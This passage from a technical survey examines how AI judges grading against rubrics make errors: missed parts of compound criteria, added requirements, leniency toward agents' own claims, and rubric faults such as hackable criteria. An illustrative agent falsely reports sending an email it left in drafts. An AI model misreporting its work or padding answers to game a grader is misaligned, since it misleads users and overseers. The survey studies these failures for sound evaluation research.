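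| Wrong level of detail (29.4%) | Related concept accepted | 8.3% | Recommends a test of iron stores | "Ask for a haemoglobin test." |
| | Only the topic matches | 21.1% | States that vitamin C helps the body absorb iron | "A good diet can improve your iron levels." |

Each of these answers contains something relevant but lacks something required. The relevant part is easy to find, but a judge notices the missing part only by checking the answer against each element of the criterion. Telling the judge to do this is not enough. The grading instructions in all four runs required a verdict of "not met" if any part of a criterion was unmet, but overlooking a missing part was still the most common error.

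The boundaries between the three families are loose, so their apparent even balance depends on how borderline cases are classified. The criterion about tea requires both advice and a reason, so an answer without the reason could also count as a partly met compound criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues' examples of a missing part include a judge that overlooked a required distinction between two categories, but by their own definition a missing contrast belongs to the family of unstated content. If every case of a missing reason, contrast or qualifier moved to the compound family, that family would grow from 36.0% to 52.6%.

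Judges sometimes wrongly pass a criterion that applies to every item in an answer. Peng and colleagues published two such cases in June 2026. One criterion limited all the information in a research report to the years 2019 to 2023. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview passed a report that stated a suitable period but relied on older evidence in places. The other criterion required a coding agent to parameterise similar tests, which means writing one test that runs on several inputs instead of several near-copies. GPT-5.4 found some parameterised tests and passed the agent, even though other tests repeated one another. Splitting these criteria into parts would not help, because each is a single requirement that the judge must check in many places.

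In another case, the judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, replaced the written rule with its own. The criterion required a coding agent to write to the user in Chinese. The agent wrote in English, and the judge passed it because the user's request was also in English. Matching the user's language is a sensible habit, but it was not what the criterion required. None of the six types describes this error well, since the judge did not overlook a missing part or confuse two concepts.

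### Whether equal proportions reveal a basic limit

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of the classified errors as gpt-oss-120b, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both judges. The mix also barely changed between medicine and science or during training. Mahmoud and colleagues infer that the errors reflect "fundamental limitations of rubric verification" rather than the weaknesses of a particular model.

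The rubrics could produce the same pattern. Suppose 360 of 1,000 unmet criteria are compound. A weak judge that passes 35% of unmet criteria, whatever their type, makes 350 errors, 126 of them on compound criteria. A strong judge that passes 5% makes 50 errors, 18 of them on compound criteria. Compound criteria account for 36% of each judge's errors, although neither judge is more likely to err on them than on other criteria. In the actual study, both judges used rubrics from one collection, RubricHub. In a sample of 500 prompts, criteria that require a specific statement carried 49.4% of the weight and criteria that require a list carried 17.9%. Testing the inference would require an error rate for each type, calculated by dividing the wrong passes by the unmet criteria of that type.

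The diagnoses may also have made the two judges look more alike than they are, because they leave out the subject matter. If GPT-4o-mini accepted a wrong statement because it didn't know the chemistry, the error would probably be diagnosed as a failure to verify the precise claim, just as it would be if the model had read carelessly.

Some of gpt-oss-120b's supposed errors may not be errors. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with medical and science experts using macro-F1 scores.

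| Grader (May 2026) | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3% | 74.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.2% | 80.1% |
| Panel, "not met" only if all three models agree | 80.5% | 80.3% |

GPT-4o-mini is clearly worse than the panel, but gpt-oss-120b is about as good, so it may be right in a fair number of the cases where it contradicts the panel. Every diagnosis is nevertheless based on the assumption that the judge failed. We can't tell how many of gpt-oss-120b's roughly 6,700 classified errors this affects, because the experts graded older GPT-4 answers against other rubrics.

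Peng and colleagues conclude almost the opposite, attributing errors more to the model than to the difficulty of the criterion, because the mistakes of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of 20.6% on coding trajectories and even less on research reports. The two findings are compatible, since two judges could each make a third of their errors on compound criteria and still misjudge different ones.

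The evidence indicates that a much better judge still makes every kind of error in the classification, but far less often. It does not establish a fundamental limit, and how far the error counts can fall is unknown. A stronger test would use judges from several companies, since both judges here came from OpenAI, and would count their errors against human labels.

### Requirements that nobody wrote

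The shares in this classification don't measure wrong fails, because the selection excluded them. Wrong fails are common enough to matter. When Mahmoud and colleagues tested candidate judges on medical answers in May 2026, gpt-oss-120b wrongly passed 4.8% of criteria and wrongly failed 3.2%, so two-fifths of its mismatches were wrong fails.

Peng and colleagues call the main mechanism behind wrong fails "requirement expansion", in which the judge adds a condition that the criterion does not contain. In their published example, Claude Opus 4.7 rejected the answer about GitHub's filters for copied code because it required particular phrasing, even though the answer contained the required substance.

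A judge can also fail a met criterion by demanding reasoning that the criterion doesn't require. Suppose a criterion requires only that an answer advise against drinking tea with iron tablets. The reply "Don't drink tea with your iron tablets" meets it, but a judge might fail the reply for not explaining why. Under the criterion in the table, which does require the explanation, the same verdict would be correct. A judge made lenient enough to pass the reply under the first criterion would wrongly pass it under the second, so changing the judge's overall strictness would only replace one error with the other.

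Peng and colleagues found that when GPT-5.4 graded coding agents, it often treated optional conditions, and conditions that were never triggered, as requirements. For example, a criterion might say that the agent must tell the user if a test fails. If every test passes, the agent has nothing to report, so a judge that fails it for staying silent has expanded the requirement.

The grading instructions may have contributed to errors of this last kind. They defined success as clearly following the requirement, and failure as violating it or not following it when it should apply. An agent whose tests all passed met neither definition, so the instructions suggested that it should not fail but gave the judge no clear reason to pass it.

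Of the six errors that Peng and colleagues describe in detail, only the one about GitHub is a wrong fail. They chose the six as illustrations, so the ratio doesn't measure how often judges expand requirements.

### Failed tasks that look finished

A judge can pass an unmet criterion because the agent says it met it. Suppose a user asks an agent to email a sales report. The agent attaches the file but leaves the email in the drafts folder, then writes, "I have sent the report." A judge that relies on that claim will pass the run.

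*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 runs in which agents operated websites, phones and desktop computers. Each judge read the agent's written thoughts and actions, saw the last five screenshots, and returned one verdict on the whole task. Human annotators had found that 440 runs succeeded and 579 failed. The table shows how often six of the judges were right about each group.

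| Judge (2026) | Successful runs accepted | Failed runs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.3% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.0% | 92.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5% | 80.3% |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 46.3% |

Across all the judges, wrong passes outnumbered wrong fails by three to one. There were more failed runs than successful ones, but if the judges had erred at the same rate on both, the ratio would have been only 1.3 to 1. Most of the judges were therefore lenient, though GPT-5.2 was clearly strict.

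A model sorted the wrong verdicts into six types, and people checked its work. In two-thirds of all errors, the judge accepted a task that the agent had left incomplete. The other wrong passes involved an operation on the wrong target, or a mishap that didn't show in the final screens or the agent's closing remarks. Sun and colleagues state that accepting incomplete tasks was every judge's most common error and made up at least 48% of its mistakes. That cannot be true of GPT-5.2, whose figures in the table imply about 45 wrong passes and 119 wrong fails. Wrong passes of every kind therefore make up 27% of its errors.

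The incorrect failing verdicts look like requirement expansion. Judges rejected runs that reached the goal by an unexpected route, runs with detours, and runs whose last screen did not visibly confirm success. The instructions said that detours alone do not make a run a failure, but as with compound criteria, the written rule did not prevent the error. The instructions also warned that the agent's account might wrongly claim success.

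Sun and colleagues attribute the leniency to the judges' reliance on the agent's text. When they removed the agent's thoughts and actions from the record, 22.7% of verdicts changed. Showing different screenshots changed only 5% to 7%, about as many as rerunning a judge with some randomness. The text clearly influences the verdicts, but removing it also lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average, so it helped the judges more than it misled them. The experiment does not isolate the effect of a false claim of success. A researcher could do that by deleting only the agent's closing statement from failed runs and counting how many still pass.

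### Seeing a fault and still giving the marks

Some judges find the fault and pass the answer anyway. The clearest examples come from school mathematics, where markers can give partial credit. For *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 high-school students' exam answers. The judges received the problem, a reference solution with marks for each step, and the student's answer. They had to identify the right and wrong steps before giving a total mark.

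One student, simplifying a trigonometric function, replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x. Gemini 3 Pro called this a major error but still gave marks for the later steps because they followed correctly from the wrong function, a convention known as error carried forward. It gave the answer 11 out of 14. The expert gave it 2 because, under the rubric, the mistake invalidated most of what came after it.

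In another, the student had to show that a sequence was geometric, meaning each term is the previous one multiplied by a constant. The student checked only the first three terms and later left the first term out of a sum. Gemini 3 Pro mentioned both faults but deducted one mark for the incomplete proof and three for the sum. Its score was 10 out of 14, while the expert gave 5.

In a third case, the judge gave credit for work it had identified as missing. A student found the correct area of a triangle but omitted several required steps. Gemini 3 Pro flagged the missing algebra but treated it as implied by the student's mention of a theorem, and gave 14 out of 14. The expert gave 9. The fourth published case is the only one in which the judge seems to have missed the problem. It accepted a fragment of a derivation as a complete alternative method and gave 7 marks where the expert gave 1.

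For a yes-or-no criterion, the same distinction would appear in the judge's explanation. A judge could pass the captain's list of sea novels, which puts *Lord Jim* (1900) before *Captains Courageous* (1897), for three different reasons.

| What went wrong | What the judge might write |
|---|---|
| It did not see the fault | "The books run from 1883 to 1952, so the criterion is met." |
| It saw the fault but did not apply the standard | "One pair is reversed, but the list is broadly chronological, so the criterion is met." |
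| Its verdict contradicts its reasoning | "One pair is reversed, so the list is out of order. Verdict: met." |

Better evidence, such as a table of the dates, would help the first judge. The second already has the evidence and needs a clearer rule about exceptions. Because judges' explanations can be misleading, a developer should confirm the diagnosis by changing the evidence or the rule and running the judge again.

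Mao and colleagues reviewed 64 answers for which Gemini 3 Pro's score differed from the expert's by at least two marks. They attributed 26 of the differences to how heavily a mistake should count, 20 to the judge being too lenient about gaps in logic, and 18 to skipped steps or unusual presentation. The first group fits a failure to apply the standard. The other two could contain either kind of failure, so we can't tell from these counts which kind is more common.

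One objection is that the judge never received the full standard, since teachers may share conventions about carried-forward errors that the rubric doesn't spell out. A second human marker, using the same rubric on 50 answers, matched the expert's total on 82.0% of them and was never two or more marks away. Gemini 3 Pro matched the expert's total on only 37.7% of the 224 answers and was at least two marks away on 28.7%. People could evidently apply the standard consistently, though shared training may have helped them.

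Mao and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro two marked answers to the same problem with each request, which should have conveyed at least part of any unwritten convention, but it still matched the expert less than 40% of the time. When they instead told it to verify the student's work before scoring, the share of totals at least two marks off rose from 28.7% to 34.8%. This suggests that extra checking does little to help a judge that has already found the mistake but gives it too little weight.

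Judges also give verdicts that contradict their own reasoning. *RUMBA* (Shevtsova, Glebkina et al., 2026) tested how well chatbots remember long conversations, using 1,543 questions in Russian and in English translation. POLLUX, a judge trained for Russian, compared the Russian answers with reference answers, and DeepSeek-R1 did the same for English. A linguist examined the 77 POLLUX verdicts and 96 DeepSeek-R1 verdicts that differed from human labels. In 21 of the POLLUX cases, the reasoning was mostly plausible but the verdict did not follow from it. Far more often, in 50 cases for POLLUX and 87 for DeepSeek-R1, the judge was wrong about whether the answer had the same essential meaning as the reference.

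The two judges erred in opposite directions. The table counts only mistakes that changed a right answer to a wrong one or the reverse.

| Judge (2026) | Too harsh | Too generous |
|---|---|---|
| POLLUX, Russian | 37 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-R1, English | 11 | 36 |

POLLUX's most common error was marking complete answers as incomplete, while DeepSeek-R1's was accepting answers with the wrong content. In another 30 cases, DeepSeek-R1 called a wrong answer incomplete, which did not affect the pass rate because both labels counted as incorrect. The difference between the judges is too large to be chance, but Shevtsova and colleagues ran them on different languages, so the cause could be the judge, the language or the translated material.

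### Why strictness changes with the domain

A judge's strictness can vary with the kind of work it grades. On coding trajectories, Peng and colleagues found GPT-5.4 strict and Claude Opus 4.7 permissive. On research reports, GPT-5.4 was permissive, often accepting partial reasoning and near matches, while Claude Opus 4.7 was strict, requiring exact facts and formatting. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was permissive on both. These descriptions come from reading the judges' errors, not from separate rates of wrong passes and wrong fails.

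The mix of met and unmet criteria can change which error is more common, even if the judge behaves the same way. In RuVerBench, the research reports meet 631 criteria and fail 984, while the coding trajectories meet 698 and fail 145. A judge that got 10% of each group wrong would fail about 63 met criteria and pass about 98 unmet ones in the reports, but fail about 70 met criteria and pass about 15 unmet ones in the coding trajectories.

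| Material | Wrong passes | Wrong fails |
|---|---|---|
| Research reports | 98 | 63 |
| Coding trajectories | about 15 | 70 |

The judge's errors make it look lenient on reports and strict on code. The change in GPT-5.4 fits this pattern and may be partly an effect of the numbers. Claude Opus 4.7 changed in the opposite direction, so there must be another cause.

The judge's instructions are one possible cause, because Peng and colleagues used a different prompt for each kind of material. For research reports, the judge had to decide whether the answer adequately expressed the main content of the criterion, which leaves room for interpretation. For coding, it had to evaluate strictly according to the description. Judges may well differ in how they respond to such wording.

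Mahmoud and colleagues used the same grading instructions in medicine and science, but GPT-4o-mini's errors differed between the two fields. The percentages are shares of all verdicts in May 2026.

| Judge | Wrong passes, medicine | Wrong passes, science | Wrong fails, medicine | Wrong fails, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 19.8% | 6.8% | 4.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.8% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 2.4% |

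A larger number of unmet criteria in science is an unlikely explanation. The same untrained model earned 30% of the available credit in science and 25% in medicine on a separate set of prompts, according to the panel's unanimous verdicts. The judge's knowledge may be the main factor. A judge that cannot distinguish two related scientific concepts has no basis for rejecting the wrong one, and GPT-4o-mini probably has less scientific knowledge than gpt-oss-120b, whose error rates hardly changed.

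A judge's accuracy also depends on whether a student or a model wrote the answer. Mao and colleagues had language models write another 224 answers to the same 14 mathematics problems, and experts marked them in the same way. Gemini 3 Pro was at least two marks off on 12.8% of the model-written answers, compared with 28.7% of the students'. Untidy presentation explains little of the gap. When the researchers rewrote 72 badly marked student answers in a standard format with the logic unchanged, 64 were still at least two marks off. Mao and colleagues suggest that students' reasoning is less predictable to models. They do not report how often the judge was too harsh or too generous with each group, so the comparison does not show whether its strictness also depends on the writer.

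A judge's usual standard may also fit one task better than another. In *OSReward*, an agent that answers a question correctly from memory fails, because the rules require it to find or confirm the answer on the computer. The same answer would pass on most question-answering tests. A judge that mainly checks whether the answer is correct would therefore look lenient on *OSReward* but accurate on those tests.

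Telling a judge to be strict may not change much. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave small open models a question, the correct answer and a student's solution, and asked whether the solution was correct. Personas such as "strict" and "lenient" changed the best judges' accuracy by at most 0.55 points. But accuracy can stay the same even when a judge becomes stricter, for example if it makes ten fewer wrong passes and ten more wrong fails.

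The subject area had a much larger effect. On WinoGrande, a test of which person or thing a pronoun refers to, Qwen3-4B was right 71.4% of the time when it had to answer in ten tokens and 94.6% when it had room to reason. On mathematics, 8 of the 13 judges that Laddha and colleagues tested both ways did better with the short verdict. Working out a pronoun takes several steps, whereas a judge can check a final number against the correct answer with little thought. A developer who moves a judge to a new domain therefore has to measure its wrong passes and wrong fails again, even if the model and prompt stay the same.

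## Errors caused by the rubric

A judge can read an answer carefully and still contradict the reference label because the criterion has two reasonable readings or depends on a fact the judge cannot check. A developer therefore needs to know whether the criterion is at fault before replacing the judge.

### Telling judge faults from criterion faults

To check whether the rubric caused an error, a developer can ask several people to label the same answer independently, run several judges on it, and rewrite the criterion to see whether the error goes away.

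| People | Judges | After a rewrite | Likely source of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | One contradicts the people | The error remains | The judge |
| Agree | Several contradict the people | The error disappears | Wording that people follow but judges misread |
| Split | Split | Both agree more | The criterion |
| Split | Agree | People now agree too | The criterion, which the judges all read in the same way |
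| Split on this answer but not on others | Agree or split | Little changes | A borderline answer or an unclear conversation |

A single disagreement between people is weak evidence that a criterion is flawed. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 34 criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, but the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether they disagreed. Most of the disagreement depended on the individual case. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the user's conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased as when it contained no uncertainty. Real medical uncertainty made no difference. These 34 are HealthBench's "consensus" criteria and are probably better worded than most, so bad wording may matter more elsewhere. A developer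 who suspects a criterion should still check whether people disagree on it across many answers.

Judges sometimes misapply wording that people would follow. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the answer doesn't ask the user for more information. In a test conversation from *Agreement Without Alignment* (October 2026), the user names a collection desk and asks where to go, and the answer only asks which desk it is. Claude Haiku 4.5 explained that the answer asks follow-up questions and should fail, then returned "met". GPT-6 Luna also returned "met". The criterion states which verdict to return, so the main fault was the judges', although the paper treats this as an ambiguity in the rubric. Rewording the criterion as "The answer asks for more information", with a negative weight, would show how much the negation contributed.

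Rewording a rubric can also improve one judge's agreement with human markers and reduce another's. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) added context and three examples to criteria for marking school essays. For word choice in one set of essays, GPT-4o's rank agreement with human markers rose from 0.45 to 0.55, where 1 means the same order, while Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 0.55 to 0.51. A developer who had tested only GPT-4o would have attributed the lower agreement to the original wording.

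Agreement among judges after a rewrite does not prove that the new wording is right. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, clarifying the guidelines brought the judges closer to one another but not to people. The judges' agreement with one another clearly improved on only one of the three benchmarks, which concerns news summaries. On that benchmark, Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure related to kappa that allows any number of raters, rose from 0.58 to 0.65 after Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote the parts on which the judges disagreed most. Rewriting other parts barely changed alpha, so the judges had disagreed most where they read the wording differently. An editor who sees only the judges' verdicts can remove an ambiguity without knowing which meaning the rubric's writers intended.

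### A marking scheme with two legitimate readings

Automated judges can also agree with one another about a rubric that qualified people disagree about. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) gave 15 law essays to three trained Thai bar examiners and 26 language-model judges. Each had the question, the official marking rules and a model answer.

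For an essay that reaches the right conclusion, the rules set the mark by the quality of the reasoning:

| Reasoning | Marks out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Unusable | 0–1 |
| Somewhat acceptable | 2–5 |
| Acceptable | 5–6 |
| Good | 7–8 |
| Very good | 9–10 |

The rules don't specify how to score an essay that reaches the right conclusion but omits the decisive section of the law. Three essays on one question did this. In one, the candidate argued from good faith but never cited section 1023/1, the good-faith exception that decides the case. Examiner A considered the reasoning unusable and gave 1 mark. Examiners B and C considered it good and gave 7 and 8. Of the automated judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro each gave 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 6. All three noted the missing section, so they disagreed with the examiners only about how much it mattered.

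Across the three essays, A's marks averaged 1.3, B's 6.7 and C's 7.2. None of the 26 judges consistently applied A's reading. Sixteen averaged between 6 and 8, six more were within a point of that range, and three averaged between 4.5 and 4.9. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came near A, with an average of 2.3, but it gave one of the essays 5.5.

On all 15 essays, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro had an alpha of 0.77, compared with 0.36 for the examiners. Without the three disputed essays, alpha was 0.79 for the judges and 0.73 for the examiners. A developer who looked only at the judges would have missed the gap in the rules. Choosing the judge that best matches the examiners' average would not reveal it either, because B and C outnumber A.

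Only one examiner's marks on three essays support a second reading of the rubric, so it is unclear how many other examiners would agree with Examiner A. A joint training session before marking might have settled the matter, but Akarajaradwong and colleagues deliberately did not hold one. The lasting fix is for the examining body to write a new rule on missing sections. Until it does, neither a score of 1 nor a score of 7 is clearly a marking error.

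### The nine faults in RIFT

*RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by people at Snorkel AI, classifies faults in rubrics instead of errors by judges. For the first version, in April 2026, three experts criticised 85 rubrics from five sources. GPT-5.2 drafted a list of categories from their comments, and the experts revised it over four rounds, ending with eight types of fault.

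The revised paper, which appeared in autumn 2026 under a new title, lists nine faults. It splits "misaligned or rigid" into two and adds another for badly chosen weights. It also drops "low signal", the label for rubrics that give good and poor answers almost the same score. The experts had agreed on that label more than on any other (kappa 0.86).

In all the examples below, a user supplies 30 invoices and asks for a one-page summary that lists each supplier's total, largest first. RIFT covers only rubrics, so it doesn't include the material in the last column.

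| Fault | Example | What can go wrong in grading |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | "The summary is clear and professional" | Judges apply their own standards and err in both directions |
| Ungrounded verification | "All the totals are correct", with no list of correct totals | The judge wrongly passes plausible figures |
| Non-atomic (compound) | "The summary gives every total, sorts them and fits on one page" | The judge overlooks a missing part and wrongly passes the answer |
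| Missing criteria | The rubric has nothing about order | The judge ignores a misordered list or penalises it under an unrelated criterion |
| Rigid | "The totals appear in a three-column table" | The judge sensibly accepts a plain list, which counts as a wrong pass |
| Redundant criteria | "The largest total comes first" and "Totals run from high to low" | One misreading produces two errors |
| Hackability | "The summary uses the word 'total' at least ten times" | The judge correctly passes padding |
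| Misaligned | "The summary recommends which suppliers to drop" | The judge correctly fails an answer that did what the user asked |
| Miscalibrated weighting | 5 points for a heading, 1 for correct totals | A mistake about the heading costs more than one about the totals |

Subjective, ungrounded and compound criteria make verdicts less reliable. The other six faults can make the score misleading even when the judge gets every verdict right, so comparing verdicts with reference labels may not reveal them. Missing criteria are especially easy to overlook. The coffee-ordering agent's rubric, for example, had no category for cart problems.

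Subjective wording seems to affect judges more than people. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five judges, including GPT-4 and Grok 4, with three people on the same answers to questions about culture. Agreement between judges and people was 88% of the agreement among the people with a checkable rubric, but only 58% and 66% with two subjective rubrics.

The right fix for a subjective term depends on why it is subjective. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) distinguishes ambiguity, where a term has several meanings, from vagueness, where the meaning is clear but the boundary is not. Its example is an OpenAI rubric for political bias that relies on terms such as "legitimate viewpoints", which political traditions define differently. Someone has to choose a meaning for such a term. A vague criterion, such as one requiring a consistently shy persona, needs examples on each side of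 the boundary.

Human-written and model-written rubrics tend to have different faults. In the first version of RIFT, the experts called 63% of human-written rubrics misaligned or rigid, compared with 20% of model-written ones. Model-written rubrics were more often subjective (87% compared with 53%) and compound (60% compared with 26%). The percentages are consistent with samples of only 19 human-written and 30 model-written rubrics, but the differences are large enough to suggest which faults a reviewer should look for first in each kind.

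### Identifying a fault from measurements

In the revised paper, Qi and colleagues tested whether measurements of a rubric can identify its fault. They took 60 expert-written rubrics for professional and command-line tasks and made 720 damaged versions, each with one of eight faults. The fault affected about half the criteria in 480 versions. The other 240 versions came from 15 of the rubrics, and the fault affected about a quarter or three-quarters of their criteria. A model did most of the damage by rewriting criteria, for instance by removing the correct figures from a criterion that still demanded accuracy. They tested the ninth fault, bad weighting, separately.

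They then took 17 measurements, which they call signals. These include the number of criteria, their relevance to the task and the content validity ratio, a long-established measure of whether raters consider a criterion essential:

ratio = (raters who call it essential − half of all raters) ÷ (half of all raters)

With five raters, the ratio runs from −1 if none considers the criterion essential to 1 if all do. Qi and colleagues trained a simple classifier to choose among the eight faults using the signals, and tested it only on tasks it had not seen in training. It identified the fault 75.0% of the time, compared with 56.7% for a strong language model asked directly and 12.5% for guessing.

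The comparison favours the signals, because they measured how each damaged rubric differed from its clean original, while the language model received only one rubric at a time and could also answer that nothing was wrong. Someone checking a real rubric usually has no clean original either. This matters most for missing, duplicated and merged criteria, where the strongest signal was the change in the number of criteria (on average 7.3 fewer, 7.3 more and 3.9 fewer), which can't be calculated without the original.

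Other signals might still work without the original. A randomly chosen clean rubric has a higher average content validity ratio than a randomly chosen hackable one 87% of the time. But the figures for rigid and misaligned rubrics are almost as high, at 85% and 82%, so a low ratio suggests that a rubric is faulty but not which type of fault it has. Real rubrics also tend to have several milder faults at once, and the experiment did not test rubrics like that.

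Language models disagree widely when they look for these faults unaided. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, had five models apply the first version of RIFT to HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark with 1,135 physician-written criteria. Depending on the model, 11.4% to 29.6% of criteria were labelled compound and 1.6% to 41.9% of rubrics were labelled hackable. Average kappa between pairs of models was between 0.08 and 0.30, depending on the fault. The same models reached 0.74 to 0.88 when they graded answers. A person therefore needs to check any faults that a single model reports.

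The test of weights should be read with similar caution. Qi and colleagues compared the experts' weights with a panel's ratings of how essential each criterion was. They could do this for only 48 of the 60 rubrics, because the panel rated all the criteria alike in the other 12. In 10 of the 48, the criteria the panel rated less essential tended to carry more weight.

However, GPT-5.5 simulated the panel's five "experts", such as a cardiologist and a documentation auditor for a review of emergency heart care. A model therefore disagreed with the human experts who wrote the rubrics, and the humans may have been right. Qi and colleagues repeated their ratings for hackable, rigid and misaligned criteria with three other models, but they report no such check for the weights.

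### Splitting a compound criterion

Suppose a clinic's chatbot has to confirm an appointment on 14 May at 10:30 at the Mill Road clinic. The rubric gives 6 points if "the message gives clear and complete details of the appointment". This criterion is compound and subjective, and it doesn't include the correct details. A better version has three criteria. The last column shows the grades for the message "See you at the Mill Road clinic on 14 May."

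| Separate criterion | Points | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The message gives the date as 14 May | 2 | met |
| The message gives the time as 10:30 | 2 | not met |
| The message gives the place as the Mill Road clinic | 2 | met |

The judge now checks three facts, and the verdicts show which one is missing. But the message still earns 4 of 6 points without the appointment time, which the patient needs to keep the appointment. If the details are useful only together, the program should award all 6 points when all three criteria are met and none otherwise. The developer still sees the separate verdicts.

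An all-or-nothing rule shifts a judge's errors toward wrong fails. Suppose the judge is right on each of the three criteria 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent. It then passes a complete message with probability 0.95³, or about 86%, and wrongly fails the other 14%. A message that lacks only the time passes if the judge misses that omission and gets the other two details right, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.95², or about 4.5%. The rule suits tasks where a wrong pass does more harm than a wrong fail.

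Some criteria lose their meaning when split. One earlier example requires an answer to advise against tea with iron tablets because tea reduces absorption. If it were split into two criteria, one would require the advice and the other a mention of reduced absorption. The answer "Don't drink tea with your iron tablets. Antacids can reduce absorption" would meet both without giving the reason for avoiding tea. Giving credit only when both are met would not catch this, so the advice and its reason should stay in one criterion.

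To measure how much splitting compound criteria changes scores, Dixit and Hosseini divided each compound criterion's points equally among its parts and had the same judge regrade the same answers. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as both chatbot and judge in September 2026, splitting "all of the following" criteria raised scores by 18.9 points in the conversations that had them, because answers now earned partial credit. Splitting "at least one of the following" criteria lowered scores by 8.4 points, because an answer that met one of three options now earned a third of the credit instead of all of it.

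These changes can occur without a judge error. Dixit and Hosseini recommend splitting, but they acknowledge that the original rule may be what its author intended. If one option is enough, the program should still award full points for one.

Automatic splitting of compound criteria also needs checking. Dixit and Hosseini had two models review 150 splits from each of two benchmarks, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench. The models approved 74% and 91% of the splits from HealthBench Professional, which marks compound criteria with standard phrases, and 27% and 73% of those from LiveMedBench, which doesn't. Because the two models' approval rates differed so much, a person who knows what a criterion was for has to decide whether its parts keep the original meaning.

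## How judge errors change benchmark scores and training rewards

Wrong verdicts count toward a model's score, whether the judge or the rubric caused them. On a benchmark, they can hide a real difference between two models or rank the worse one first. In training, they affect which kinds of answer the model learns to give.

### From verdicts to a pass rate

Suppose a model's answers meet a share p of all the criteria. Call the judge's accuracy on met criteria Se (for sensitivity) and its accuracy on unmet criteria Sp (for specificity). The verdict "met" then goes to two groups: met criteria that the judge recognises, p × Se of the total, and unmet criteria that it wrongly passes, (1 − p) × (1 − Sp). The observed pass rate q is their sum:

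q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

The table applies this to a lenient judge with Se = 0.95 and Sp = 0.70.

| True pass rate | Correct passes | Wrong passes | Observed pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% | 12% | 69% |
| 70% | 66.5% | 9% | 75.5% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 3% | 88.5% |

The judge overrates the first two models and slightly underrates the third, because a stronger model produces fewer failures that the judge can wrongly pass and more successes that it can wrongly fail. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the bias changes from overrating to underrating when the true pass rate exceeds (1 − Sp) ÷ (2 − Se − Sp), which is about 86% here.

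The 10-point gap between the first two models shrinks to 6.5 points. Any true difference shrinks in the same proportion, because the formula multiplies it by Se + Sp − 1, known as Youden's J, which is 0.65 for this judge. J is also twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so it can be calculated from published figures. On the coding trajectories that Peng and colleagues used in June 2026, GPT-5.4's balanced accuracy of 89.4% gives a J of 0.79, and Qwen3.5-27B's 74.0% gives 0.48. With Qwen3.5-27B as the judge, a real 10-point improvement would appear as less than 5 points.

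Judges differ in sensitivity and specificity, so they can give the same answers very different scores. In March 2026, Pan and colleagues had three judges score answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on the instruction-following benchmark CFBench. When each judge checked all the criteria in one request without reasoning, the scores ranged from 55% (GPT-5.1) to 80% (GPT-4o). When the judges checked each criterion separately and gave their reasons first, the range narrowed to 62–74%.

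The first comparison implies that GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o gave opposite verdicts on at least about a quarter of the criteria. Without human labels, we can't tell which score was more accurate. The remaining 12-point range is large enough that a change of judge could be mistaken for an improvement in the model.

### How errors can reverse a ranking

If Se and Sp are the same for every model and J is above zero, judge errors shrink the gaps between models' scores but keep the models in the right order. But error rates often depend on the type of criterion, and models fail on different types. In this example, the judge never fails a criterion that the response meets.

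| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria met, out of 100 | 70 | 75 |
| Criteria failed | 30, all about order | 25, all about content |
| Share of failures that the judge wrongly passes | 60% | 10% |
| Wrong passes | 18 | 2.5 |
| Observed score | 88 | 77.5 |

Model B is 5 points better but appears 10.5 points worse. Taking a majority vote over several runs would widen that apparent gap. If each verdict is an independent draw, three votes raise the rate of wrong passes on order from 60% to about 65% and lower it on content from 10% to about 3%, so the scores become 89.4 and 75.7. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) point out in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* that voting pushes a judge's accuracy on each kind of case further from 50%.

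Judges can also miss more successes when an agent's trajectory is long. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of AgentRewardBench, a 2025 collection of web-agent trajectories with expert labels. As the judge, GPT-4o recognised 88.4% of the successes among the shortest third of the trajectories but only 36.4% among the longest third. An agent that takes more steps to finish a task would therefore be more likely to lose points when it succeeds, although trajectory length may not be the only cause of the drop.

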